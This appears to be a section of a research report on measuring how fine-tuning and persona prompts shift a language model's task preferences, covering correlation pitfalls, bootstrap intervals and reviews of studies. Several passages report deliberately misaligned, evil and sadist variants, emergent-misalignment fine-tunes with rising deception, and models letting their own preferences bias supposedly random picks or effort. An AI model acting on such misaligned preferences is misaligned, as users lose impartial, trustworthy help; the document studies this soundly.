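If a researcher measures the shifts from two kinds of training by subtracting the same run of the starting model from both variants, the correlation between those shifts is misleading.

Suppose training changed neither variant. Every true utility cancels, and only the errors remain. If e₀ is a task's error in the baseline run and e₁ and e₂ are its errors in the two variants, the shifts are:

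shift of P = e₁ − e₀

shift of Q = e₂ − e₀

Both shifts include the baseline error e₀. If all three errors are independent and have the same variance v, the shifts have covariance v and each has variance 2v, so their correlation is v/2v, or 0.5. On a plot, this would look like good evidence that both kinds of training pushed the model in the same direction.

Asking the starting model more questions reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If the starting model's error variance is a quarter of each variant's, the shifts of the unchanged variants still correlate at 0.2.

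The same error can hide a real negative correlation between two variants' shifts. Suppose the true shifts each have a variance of 2v and their correlation is −0.5. Their covariance is then −v, and the error in the shared baseline adds v, so the observed correlation is zero.

With a separate baseline run for each variant, the errors in the two shifts are independent and the opposed variants correlate at −0.25. The correlation has the right sign but is still attenuated, because half the variance of each shift is noise. Spearman's correction brings it back to −0.5. Two baseline runs are enough for a study with many variants, as long as the two variants in each pair use different runs. Averaging the results over both ways of assigning the runs to the pair uses all the data.

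Subtracting a common baseline distorts the correlation much less when the values are averages over many tasks, because these contain little noise. Gilg and colleagues subtract the default assistant's topic averages from each persona's, but they don't correlate the differences, only display them.

Even with separate baselines, two variants' shifts can correlate because both variants have lost the same old preferences. If training gives the variants entirely new preferences, unrelated to each other and to the starting model's, their shifts will correlate at 0.5 even without estimation error. That correlation reflects a real similarity in what the variants lost, but it doesn't mean that they acquired similar new preferences. The correlation between their utilities is zero here, which shows that their new preferences are unrelated.

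### Lists of the tasks that moved most

Sorting tasks by how much their utility changed also puts tasks with large estimation errors near the top of the list. If each utility has a standard error of 0.32, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.45. Among 1,000 tasks whose utilities haven't changed, the largest apparent shift will typically be about 1.5. If that shift were real, the variant would pick the task 93% of the time over another that the starting model found equally attractive.

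Testing each task at the usual 5% level would flag about 50 of those 1,000 unchanged tasks. The strictest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for a shift to about 1.8. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and often more useful here. It sorts the tasks from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of a shift at least that large if the task hasn't changed. It then finds the last position k where the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/1,000 and flags every task up to that position. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged tasks should be false alarms.

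Suppose the utilities of 50 of 1,000 tasks have truly changed by 2 units and the rest haven't changed. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by 1,000 would detect about 32 of the 50 changes. Benjamini–Hochberg would detect about 46, but would also flag two or three tasks whose utilities hadn't changed.

Even the tasks that really changed will usually have shifted less than the list shows, because a task is more likely to make the list if its error points in the same direction as its true shift. If the true shifts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, an observed shift of 1.5 corresponds to a true shift of about 0.46 on average. Discarding the worst-measured tasks reduces this exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. A better method is to choose the tasks using one run of each model and estimate their shifts using another run of each, because errors in the second pair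 of runs had no influence on the choice of tasks.

#### Regression to the mean

Tasks at the ends of the starting model's scale tend to move towards the middle in the variant, whether or not training changed them. They are at the ends partly because of estimation errors, and measuring the variant introduces new errors. If both lists have a standard deviation of 1, a task at z in the starting model will be at rz in the variant on average, where r is the observed correlation.

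If a researcher selects harmful tasks with estimated utilities 2 standard deviations below the starting model's average, those tasks would average −1.88 in a second run of the same model with a reliability of 0.94, and −1.50 in the variant with identical preferences and a reliability of 0.60. The researcher would see the harmful tasks rise by half a standard deviation and might conclude that fine-tuning had weakened the model's aversion to harm. To avoid this, the researcher can define the group by the tasks' content instead of their utilities, or select the tasks using one run of the starting model and compare the variant with another run. Standardising still exaggerates a noisy variant's rise, because noise inflates the standard deviation used to standardise. Fits with the same fixed σ avoid this particular problem, but they will show a real loss of decisiveness as movement towards the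 middle.

### What the usual interval leaves out

The usual confidence interval for a correlation uses Fisher's transformation z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent tasks. For r = 0.75 and 1,000 tasks, the 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 0.78. In the earlier example, two models with identical preferences would show a correlation of 0.75, so this interval excludes the true value of 1. The interval describes how much r would vary if one drew other tasks from the same pool and measured them with the same amount of error.

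Four things could have turned out differently in a study of fine-tuned variants:

| What could vary | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|
| The choices, including the sampled answers, pairs and orders | Repeat the run for both models |
| The tasks | Resample them, by topic if tasks within a topic are similar |
| The wording of the question | Use several templates for both models |
| The fine-tuning seed | Train again on the same data |

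The seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. In fine-tuning, it usually sets the order of the training examples and the adapter's initial values, so training on the same data with different seeds can produce somewhat different variants. Suppose five variants, each trained with a different seed, have corrected correlations of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.78 with the starting model. The average is 0.88, and the 95% interval for the average over all possible seeds runs from about 0.79 to 0.97. If the researcher had trained only one variant and tested it on 10,000 tasks, the interval for its correlation could have been less than 0.01 wide, but it would not have included the variation between seeds.

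To claim that poetry data changes preferences more than legal data, a researcher needs to fine-tune models on each dataset with several seeds. Someone deciding whether to release a particular variant can ignore variation between seeds, because only that variant's preferences matter.

#### Resampling at several levels

*The MultiBERTs* (2021), which accompanies a set of retrained copies of Google's language model BERT, proposes a bootstrap for results that depend on more than one source of randomness. It covers the seeds of the original training, the seeds of the fine-tuning and the finite set of test items together. The same idea works for utilities. Suppose a researcher has trained five variants with different seeds and measured each of them, and the starting model, twice in each of three wordings:

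1. Draw five seeds from the five, with replacement, so that some appear more than once. Draw three wordings the same way.
2. Resample the tasks by topic, as before, and use the same ones for every model.
3. For each combination of drawn seed and wording, calculate the reliabilities and the corrected correlation from the two runs of each model.
4. Average the corrected correlations.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range of the middle 95% of the averages.

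Six models, three wordings and two runs make 36 measurements. If each of 1,000 tasks appears in 15 pairwise comparisons, each measurement takes 7,500 questions, for a total of 270,000.

The procedure resamples tasks rather than individual choices, because resampling choices would add a second layer of noise to utilities that are already noisy. With reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.60, refitting to resampled choices would lower an observed correlation of 0.70 to about 0.57 on average, and the interval would be centred on the wrong value. Resampling tasks already captures most of the random variation from choices, since each task's estimated utility includes its own error. The procedure also recalculates the reliabilities in every round, so the interval reflects their uncertainty.

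Three wordings and five seeds are too few for a very accurate interval. The bootstrap will underestimate the variation between seeds by about 10% and between wordings by about 18%. The result also applies only to that starting model.

### Null comparisons

To interpret a correlation between a starting model and its fine-tuned variant, it helps to know what correlation the same procedure gives when the underlying utilities haven't changed. The simplest way to estimate this is to run the procedure twice on the starting model and correlate the results. This baseline includes the noise in the starting model's estimated utilities but not the extra noise in the variant's. With that extra noise, the expected correlation falls to √(R₁R₂) even if the underlying utilities are identical, where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' estimates.

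In this invented example, the variant of interest was trained to be sarcastic. A stricter comparison uses another variant, fine-tuned on neutral data with the same number of examples and training settings. It shows how much any fine-tuning of this kind would change the utilities.

| Compared with one run of the starting model | Reliability | Expected r if nothing changed | Observed r | Corrected r |
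|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, second run | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Variant trained on neutral data | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Variant trained on sarcastic replies | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

The observed correlation for the sarcastic variant is 0.24 lower than the one for the second run, but most of this gap is noise. After correction, the variant's correlation is 0.07 below 1, and neutral training alone accounts for 0.02 of that difference.

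Which replies count as neutral is debatable. The starting model's own replies are easy to get, but training on them tends to change the weights very little, which may set too easy a standard. Rewriting the sarcastic variant's training replies in a plain tone would give a closer match, because the subjects and lengths would stay about the same.

The neutral variant also needs several seeds. With five seeds of each variant, the five sarcastic models would have the five lowest correlations by chance 1 time in 252. With three of each, this would happen 1 time in 20.

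#### Simulated variants

Null comparisons test the procedure only when the right answer is no change. Simulated choices can test it in other cases. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran such a simulation with 20 vision models that predict which of three images people will pick as the odd one out. They generated artificial answers from one model, fitted all 20 models to those answers, and checked whether the model that generated the answers predicted them best. It was the best predictor less than 80% of the time, even with millions of answers. They attribute many of the mistakes to the flexible transformation that they fitted to each model. A utility correlation involves no such transformation, so the failure rate itself doesn't apply to it.

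They adjusted the randomness of each model's artificial answers to match how often people agree with one another. A researcher can do something similar for utilities by inventing a variant whose true correlation with the starting model is, say, 0.90, giving it the real variant's decisiveness and refusal rate, and putting its simulated choices through the whole procedure. The starting model's fitted utilities include estimation error, so they are too spread out to use as the true utilities. Multiplying their deviations from the average by √R₁ roughly corrects the spread, and simulated repeat runs should then correlate about as well as the real ones do.

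## What comparisons of fine-tuned and prompted models have found

Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities of models from several developers and trained one model to have different utilities. Gilg and colleagues' work is closer to the comparison this report describes. They compared a starting model with its fine-tuned variants and measured one unchanged model under several prompted personas.

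### Utility convergence

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, which they call utility convergence. The trend appeared across several model families among the 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models in their study. They show the similarities as a coloured grid and state no values in the text, so the direction of the trend is clearer than its size. It's also unclear which models the trend covers, because their list includes 28 open-weight models instead of 18. All the models are from an older generation, dating from 2024 or earlier.

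The researchers suggest that large models make similar evaluations because of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which models from different developers learn from much of the same text. Large models may therefore come to describe the world in similar ways, which could lead them to evaluate it similarly. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Every model studied is a chat model, so they also share goals from later training, such as being helpful and refusing dangerous requests. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing models before any chat training, or by giving the same pre-trained model several kinds of chat training.

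Noise could also produce the trend. In the same study, larger models were more decisive, their utilities predicted held-out choices better, and they showed less position bias, all of which should make their utilities more reliable. If the true utilities of any two models correlate at 0.80 regardless of size, and reliability is 0.50 for small models and 0.95 for large ones, the observed correlation will be 0.40 between small models and 0.76 between large ones. This would look like convergence even though the true correlation is the same. Mazeika and colleagues asked most questions ten times, which reduces sampling error, so noise may explain only part of the trend. Measuring each model's utilities a second time would show how much of the trend remains after correcting for noise.

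Better comprehension is another possible explanation for the growing similarity. The smallest model on the list has half a billion parameters and may not reliably understand what a described outcome would mean. The 500 outcomes include receiving $10, receiving $500,000 and a devastating asteroid impact. As models get better at understanding such descriptions, they will agree more about the obvious comparisons. The resulting similarity in their utilities is real, but it is little evidence of whether they agree on anything people dispute.

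The study has some evidence on disputed questions. Mazeika and colleagues measured utilities for 150 American policy proposals and compared the models with more than 30 politicians and party averages, all simulated by Llama 3.3 70B. They used principal component analysis to plot each utility vector as a point on a map, whose two axes are the weighted combinations of proposals on which the vectors differ most. Most of the language models were close together, but the politicians also helped determine the axes, so the map is best at showing how politicians differ. Models could disagree in ways the map barely shows, and correlating their policy utilities directly would be a better test.

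*Do LLMs have stable preferences* measured how much two newer models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, liked twelve tasks. The two models' ratings for each task had the same sign, but some differed substantially in size. The ratings also changed when the models had to answer in a structured format instead of free text. Twelve tasks are too few to show whether the convergence of 2025 has continued.

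### Training a model towards a citizens' assembly

The citizens' assembly experiment shows that fine-tuning can move a model's choices towards a chosen target. As described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with the simulated assembly's majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Mazeika and colleagues trained it on 10,196 questions and tested it on another 2,550. For each training question they knew p, the share of simulated citizens who chose the first outcome, and they minimised:

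−p · ln P(A) − (1 − p) · ln P(B)

P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities of answering "A" and "B". If these are its only two answers, the expression is lowest when P(A) equals p. Training therefore taught the model both which side won and how divided the assembly was. A second term penalised changes in the model's internal activity on ordinary instructions, to preserve its other abilities.

The paper reports accuracy but no utility correlation. If the utilities are jointly normal and the test pairs are a random sample, the earlier formula converts the starting model's 73.2% agreement with the assembly into a correlation of about 0.67, and the variant's 90.6% into about 0.96. These correlations correspond to angles of 48 and 17 degrees from the assembly. The starting model and the variant are therefore between 31 and 65 degrees apart, so their correlation could be anywhere from 0.42 to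 0.85. Accuracy shows how close the variant came to the target, but only loosely limits how far it moved from the starting model.

The majority vote is also a noisy target, because only six simulated citizens voted on each question. If 60% of the population they came from prefers one outcome, and they vote independently, they will tie 28% of the time and side with the minority 18% of the time. A model that matched the population perfectly would therefore still disagree with the assembly on some close questions.

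The experiment is also an easy case because the training questions had the same form as the test questions. Most people who fine-tune a model train it on conversations or documents, and any change in utilities is a side effect. The one sign of a wider change was that the variant showed visibly less bias than the starting model on the political map.

### Character-trained variants of Llama

The published work closest to a comparison of fine-tuned variants is an appendix by Gilg and colleagues. They used 1,000 tasks to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with variants that Sharan Maiya and others had trained to have particular characters. These variants are LoRA adapters, which Gilg and colleagues merged into the model's weights.

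*Character training side effects* (2026) describes the training. Each character has a written constitution that sets out how it should behave. A stronger model uses the constitution to answer a set of prompts in character, and the unmodified student model answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimisation then trains the student to make the stronger model's answers more likely relative to its own. The second stage is supervised training that the developers call introspective. The finished variant doesn't need the constitution in its prompt. The first stage trains the model in how to answer requests, whereas the citizens' assembly experiment trained a model in which of two options to pick.

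The utility correlation between the starting model and one variant, trained to be misaligned, was −0.14. Gilg and colleagues give only this one of the correlations as a number in the text and show the others in a chart. Their counts of the variants don't match. In the text, they mention eleven characters plus the misaligned variant but name only ten characters. In the chart, they count eleven variants, which would fit ten characters plus the misaligned variant.

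The correlation of −0.14 means the two models' preferences are nearly unrelated, not reversed. Noise cannot explain the lack of a full reversal, because even if both models had a reliability of only 0.50, the corrected correlation would be −0.28.

It is less certain that the correlation is negative than that it is weak. With 1,000 independent tasks, the 95% interval would run from about −0.20 to −0.08. If similarity within topics means the tasks provide only as much information as about 54 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.13. The result is good evidence that the misaligned variant's ranking has little in common with the starting model's, at least on this mix of tasks, but weak evidence that the two would still be negatively correlated on a different range of topics.

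The harmless characters are a useful comparison because they show how much character training changes utilities when the training isn't meant to cause misalignment. But they can't replace a variant trained on neutral data, because a mathematical or poetic character should change preferences too.

### How far prompts move preferences

For their main experiments, Gilg and colleagues wanted a few prompted personas with clearly different preferences. They began with the 16 utility vectors for Gemma-3-27B mentioned earlier, 15 with a persona prompt and one without. They mapped these using principal component analysis and took one persona from each cluster. They treated two personas as redundant if their correlation was above 0.75. Aura, a character who claims to have subjective experience, correlated with a poet persona at 0.79, so they kept Aura to represent that region of the map.

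This map omits nearly half of the variation between personas. Two personas can be close together on it and still have quite different utilities, so it is sensible to check the correlations as well. The 0.75 limit also depends on noise. If reliability were 0.75, even two runs of the same persona would only just reach it.

The final set was a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an evil character, Aura and the default assistant. Gilg and colleagues measured the utilities of all seven again on 6,000 tasks. Some of the correlations they found are below, with the share of task pairs that are ranked the same way if the utilities are jointly normal.

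| Comparison on Gemma-3-27B | Tasks | Utility correlation | Pairs ranked alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default and "You are a helpful assistant" | 200 | 0.975 | 93% |
| Aura and poet | 500 | 0.79 | 79% |
| Mathematician and strategist | 6,000 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Default and evil | 6,000 | −0.146 | 45% |
| Slacker and evil | 6,000 | −0.27 | 41% |

All 21 correlations between the final seven personas were between -0.51 and 0.51, which shows that a paragraph of text can change a model's measured preferences a great deal. It doesn't show how much a typical persona prompt changes them, because the researchers picked these personas to differ from one another.

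A short prompt can greatly change a model's utilities when the tasks relate to the prompt. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, Gilg prompted Gemma to strongly like or dislike a subject such as cheese, cats or gardening. The resulting utilities correlated with the default ones at only 0.11. The experiment included tasks about those subjects, which may explain why the correlation was even lower than for some of the full personas.

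#### What the evil persona's correlation can hide

The evil persona was the only one in the first round whose utilities correlated negatively with the default assistant's. The correlation was weak (−0.146), even though Gemma was told to enjoy cruelty and be disgusted by constructive tasks. The mix of tasks is probably part of the reason. About 10% of them come from BailBench, and the two personas can disagree completely about its harmful requests while having unrelated or even similar preferences among the other tasks.

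Suppose harmful tasks average g standard deviations below harmless ones for the assistant and g above them for the evil persona, measured by the spread within each group. Write c for the correlation between the two personas' utilities within each group. With 10% harmful tasks:

r = (c − 0.09g²) / (1 + 0.09g²)

The overall correlation is −0.146 if c is 0 and g is 1.4, but also if c is 0.30 and g is 2.4. In the first case, the prompt has erased the assistant's other preferences and moderately reversed its aversion to harm. In the second, some of the other preferences remain and the reversal is much stronger. We can't tell from the overall correlation which case is closer to the truth, but we could from separate correlations for harmful and harmless tasks.

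Gilg and colleagues' lists of extreme tasks also suggest that personas change some preferences and leave others in place. The default assistant's three lowest-ranked tasks are all requests for help with bribery or fraud. The slacker is described only as avoiding effort, but its lowest three tasks are about hijacking accounts, improperly sealing criminal records and fraudulently collecting ballots, so Gemma seems to have kept its usual aversion to harm. The mathematician's lowest three are all fiction, including a story about a dog and a cat who become friends. The evil persona's lowest three are harmless requests, such as naming types of renewable energy.

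A model may also only partly adopt a prompted persona. In one example, Gemma, given the evil prompt and asked what makes a meaningful life, replied that it was a harmless AI and refused to play the part. The evil persona's utilities may therefore mix the character's preferences with the assistant's. Fine-tuning can weaken such refusals, and the models, tasks and characters also differed, so the near-identical values of −0.146 for the evil prompt and −0.14 for the misaligned Llama don't show that prompting and fine-tuning have equal effects.

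### Utility correlation as a baseline for probes

Gilg and colleagues mainly used these correlations to answer a question about the model's internals. They wanted to know whether different personas represent their preferences in the same way. To find out, they trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict a task's utility from the model's internal activity:

predicted utility = w · x + b

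Here x is the list of numbers in one layer of the model at the end of the task prompt (5,376 numbers for Gemma). The weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to measured utilities for 4,000 tasks. The default assistant's probe predicted the assistant's utilities with a correlation of 0.867 on held-out tasks and 0.834 on topics left out of training.

They then ran the assistant's probe on Gemma's activity under other personas and compared its predictions with those personas' own utilities. A positive correlation isn't enough to show that the probe has detected a persona's preferences. If the strategist persona likes many of the same tasks as the assistant, a probe that always predicts the assistant's utilities will do fairly well on the strategist too. The correlation between the two personas' utilities measures how well such a probe would do, so the correlation between the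 probe's predictions and the strategist's utilities needs to be higher than that.

The clearest case is the evil persona, where a probe that merely repeated the assistant's utilities should score −0.146, but the actual probe scored 0.243. In all 42 combinations of a probe trained on one of the seven personas and tested on another, the probe's predictions correlated with the second persona's utilities more strongly than the first persona's utilities did.

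#### Can noise explain the difference?

Estimation error makes this baseline slightly too small in magnitude. The assistant's measured utilities are noisy, and a probe fitted to thousands of them can average out much of the noise. A probe could therefore beat the baseline just by estimating the assistant's preferences with less noise.

The effect is small at the reliability of 0.94 that Gilg found in repeat runs, because dividing by √0.94, or 0.97, raises a correlation by only about 3%. The highest utility correlation between the assistant and another persona would rise from about 0.45 to 0.46. For the evil persona, the correction moves the baseline from −0.146 to −0.151 and increases the probe's lead. Noise in the evil persona's utilities affects the baseline and the probe's score in the same proportion, and errors in the probe's own predictions would pull its score towards zero but not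 past it. These random errors therefore can't explain the change from −0.146 to 0.243.

#### How much do the personas share?

The probe's lead over its baseline shows that its predictions change with the persona, but at 0.243 they are still poor. A probe whose output was a weighted average of the two personas' standardised utilities, with no other error, would reach 0.243 with a weight of 28% on the evil persona's utilities and 72% on the assistant's. The probe could therefore beat its baseline while mostly predicting what the assistant would choose.

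Other results in the paper support this more modest interpretation. For the six personas other than the assistant, Gilg and colleagues found that a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.674 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on and 0.43 with those of the persona it was tested on. The predictions therefore followed the tested persona to some extent, but usually resembled the training persona more. With 2,000 training tasks in total, the average correlation on a persona left out of the training rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four.

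The result for the evil persona also seems sensitive to the details of the experiment. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the assistant's probe scored −0.16 on a persona with the same name, Damien Kross, and a very similar description. That experiment used a different task set and trained the probe on a different layer and position in the text. The probe may still have scored higher than the utility correlation, if that was below −0.16, but the positive sign in the later paper needs replication.

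Gilg and colleagues have also become more cautious. They described the representation as "largely shared across personas" in the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper, but in a later revision they claim only that some preference information transfers between the prompted personas they tested.

Gilg trained a second probe on the activity of Gemma as it was before chat training, and its predictions correlated with the finished model's utilities at 0.63. Much of the information needed to predict the finished model's preferences therefore exists after pre-training, which fits Mazeika and colleagues' preferred explanation of utility convergence. But the pre-trained model may not have had those preferences, since a model can represent that a request is for a maths proof without being more likely to pick it. The probe trained on the finished model outperformed the second probe most on maths, coding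 and safety-related topics, which chat training tends to emphasise.

### Probes on fine-tuned models

The evidence for shared representations is mixed when a persona comes from fine-tuning. Gilg and colleagues found that probes also outperformed the utility correlation on the character-trained Llama variants. In an online comment, apparently about these variants, gilg_oscar added that the method works less well for personas that differ more from the assistant.

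The fine-tuned sadist gave a much weaker result. Gilg and colleagues made it by training Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples. Half were written in the sadist's voice, and half were medical and financial answers from research on emergent misalignment, included to keep the model coherent. The fine-tuned model scored within about one point of the original on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. Its ranking of topics reversed, so that mathematics came last and the top topics were harmful requests, security and legal questions, and attempts to manipulate a model.

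On the 1,207 tasks for which both models had utilities, predictions from the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and predictions from the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's. Each probe predicted its own model's utilities far better. Noise in the sadist's utilities doesn't explain the weak transfer, because even if their reliability were 0.50, correcting for it would only change −0.10 to −0.14.

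Gilg and colleagues compare these scores with the 0.4 to 0.7 typical of the prompted personas on Gemma. By their earlier argument, the better comparison is the utility correlation between the sadist and the assistant, which they don't give here. Since the topics changed places, that correlation may well be negative. If it were −0.40, a probe score of −0.10 would exceed it by 0.30, close to the 0.39 lead for the evil persona on Gemma. The probe transfers poorly, but without the utility correlation as a baseline, we can't say whether the two models share less than Gemma's personas do.

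The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of changing the weights. Half of the sadist training examples included the sadist prompt, and the researchers kept this prompt when they measured the utilities and trained the probe, so the measured model differed from the assistant in both weights and prompt. It was also much larger than Gemma and had a different architecture. Gilg and colleagues mention that smaller models may have to reuse representations that larger ones can keep separate.

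Measuring the starting and fine-tuned Qwen models, each with and without the sadist prompt, would settle much of this. The correlation between the two models without the prompt would show the effect of the weights alone, and the correlation between the starting model with and without the prompt would show the effect of the prompt alone. If the prompted starting model also resisted the assistant's probe, the cause would have to be something about Qwen or the persona rather than fine-tuning.

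### Fine-tuned variants compared by other measures

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three misaligned fine-tunes of one model, trained on medical, financial and sports data. One of its measures, which is close to a preference, is how much fine-tuning changed the log-likelihood of a fixed misaligned answer relative to a fixed aligned answer to the same prompt. Across ten validation pairs, the average shift toward the misaligned answer was 0.290 for the medical and sports models and 0.296 for the financial model. The shift was positive on nine of the ten pairs for each model.

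These averages are very similar, but the three variants could have reached them through changes in different pairs. Correlating the shifts pair by pair would test this. It would also avoid one of the problems with utilities, because the researchers can calculate log-likelihoods directly instead of estimating them from sampled choices, so the shared starting model adds no sampling error. But ten pairs are too few for a precise correlation, and all the fixed answers came from the medical variant.

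The three variants looked less alike when they wrote their own answers. On 168 prompts with eight answers each, the share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the medical variant, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports. Comparing models on fixed answers can miss differences in how often they produce misaligned answers.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers far more variants, from eight open-weight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets, and scores several kinds of behaviour separately. Deception rose fairly consistently across models, but the other changes varied a lot in size and nature. The researchers conclude that a single misalignment rate hides these patterns. A single utility correlation can similarly hide which topics changed. Coherence also fell in every model, and some models lost capabilities. Either change could lower a utility correlation.

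Each combination of model and dataset had only one seed and one LoRA configuration, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs. The character-trained Llamas have the same limitation, since each character has only one adapter.

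## What a utility correlation says about behaviour

A utility correlation compares two models only on their forced choices. Calling 1 − r a behavioural distance implies that models with dissimilar utilities also act differently in other situations. That is true only if each model's utilities predict its other behaviour, or if fine-tuning changes utilities and behaviour together. Most published studies test only whether a model's utilities predict its own behaviour, and their results are mixed.

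### Behaviour that utilities predict

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, which a model answers in its own words instead of with a letter. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The strength of this result depends on the number of options, since guessing would give 50% with two options and 20% with five. Noise in the model's choices also limits how high the rate can go, as it does for held-out accuracy. With two options and a decisiveness of 61, the limit would be about 80%. The result shows that utilities fitted to lettered choices also predict answers in the model's own words, but the model is still only saying what it would pick.

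In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to choose between all 2,556 pairs of 72 donation recipients, and ranked the recipients for each model. They then tested whether these rankings predicted the models' responses to separate requests. When a user asked which of two recipients to give to, the advice closely followed the model's ranking, with Spearman correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

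The pairwise advice is so similar to the original question that we learn little about new behaviour from its very high correlations. The refusals are more informative because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing.

Effects on the quality of a model's work were much weaker. Slama and colleagues gave five models reading questions and said that correct answers would earn money for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the recipient high. In one of them, accuracy and preference correlated at 0.64, yet accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. A high correlation can therefore describe a consistent effect that is too small to matter. Of the other three models, one tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, and two showed no clear relationship. The researchers found no effect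 on longer tasks that required tools, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

Preferences can also influence answers they aren't supposed to influence. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how much they liked various human leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they said they preferred, even when they had a clock they could have used to choose randomly. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Betley and colleagues caution that some of their tasks are artificial and many of the biases are small.

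Results from games are less encouraging. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then uses those preferences to predict choices in the last round of several games, where players have no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the money the model itself would receive. For the partner's payoff and environmental outcomes, the error varied by game and model.

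### Whether preferred outcomes improve a model's work

Zhou and Ackerman ran the most direct test of whether utilities act as incentives. They fitted utilities for seven models in four subjects, then told each model that it was entering a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each trial used two prompts that differed only in this outcome, with one outcome taken from the upper third of that model's own ranking and the other from the lower third.

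The models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. There were 75 pairs of texts for each combination of model, task and subject, or 8,400 pairs in total. Three other language models compared the texts in each pair, in both orders, without seeing the outcomes. The majority decided the winner, and ties didn't count towards the win rates.

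Zhou and Ackerman ran the same kind of comparison with other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could write better or worse texts and that the judges would detect the difference.

| Prompt | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make the greatest effort | Same prompt without it | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
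| "World-class" at the task | "Skilled" at the task | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

High-ranked outcomes made no reliable difference. Their win rate ranged from 47.9% for translations to 53.8% for grant abstracts, and the intervals for all four tasks included 50%. They showed no clear benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the instruction to make an effort helped in 25. That instruction also made essays about 17 words longer, while a high-ranked outcome added 0.3 words, well within the margin of error.

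The judges decided only 3,865 of the 8,400 main pairs, but any effect they missed is probably small. At the top of the interval, the high-ranked outcome would have produced the better text in 53.6% of decided pairs. That is about 25% of all pairs, compared with 21% in which it would have produced the worse text.

#### Were the models already doing their best?

In the effort test, Zhou and Ackerman compared texts written for high-ranked outcomes with texts from the baseline prompt. Those for high-ranked outcomes won 48.6% of the time (45.7–51.4%). The models could have written better, since telling them to make an effort produced texts that easily beat the same baseline, but the high-ranked outcomes didn't induce them to do so.

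This is a good reply, although the baseline did include an incentive, the promise of funding for treatment at a children's hospital. The reply also doesn't explain why the outcomes had no effect. Slama and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful may push it to perform well regardless of who benefits. Such a model could have preferences that affect what it chooses but not how hard it works.

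The null result doesn't seem to come from too little thinking or too narrow a range of outcomes either. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference. Across all pairs, a larger utility gap between the two outcomes didn't reliably raise the win rate. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%. With about 387 decided pairs, that is nearly three standard errors above 50%, so a small effect at the extremes remains possible.

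The researchers chose the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained the models against them. They didn't place these outcomes in the models' rankings, but the outcomes would presumably have come last. If so, utilities may predict worse work for outcomes at the very bottom of the scale, even though they predict nothing over the rest of it.

Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the newest frontier models, and the utilities in their experiment are for outcomes, not tasks. A high utility for proving theorems predicts that a model will choose to write a proof when given the choice. Their experiment doesn't contradict that prediction, because the models never chose what to write.

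### From one model to two

Suppose we measure some behaviour for each task, such as how often a model refuses it, and this behaviour correlates with the model's utilities at a. If a is the same for two models whose utilities correlate at r, their behaviours correlate at:

a²r + (1 − a²)s

Here s is the correlation between the parts of the two models' behaviour that their utilities don't explain. The formula assumes that these parts are unrelated to either model's utilities. With values of a from the middle of the ranges Slama and colleagues found, the formula shows how much a fall in r from 1 to 0.5 would matter if s stayed the same.

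| Behaviour | a | Fall in the correlation between the models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise donation advice | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Dividing $100,000 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Refusing to give advice | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| A behaviour unrelated to utilities | 0 | 0 |

But s may change. Training a model on insults could change both its tone and its choice of tasks, even if neither causes the other. Variants with a low r would then tend to have a low s too, so r would be a useful warning of changed behaviour even if a were zero. The writing experiment therefore can't show whether utility correlations are useful for comparing variants.

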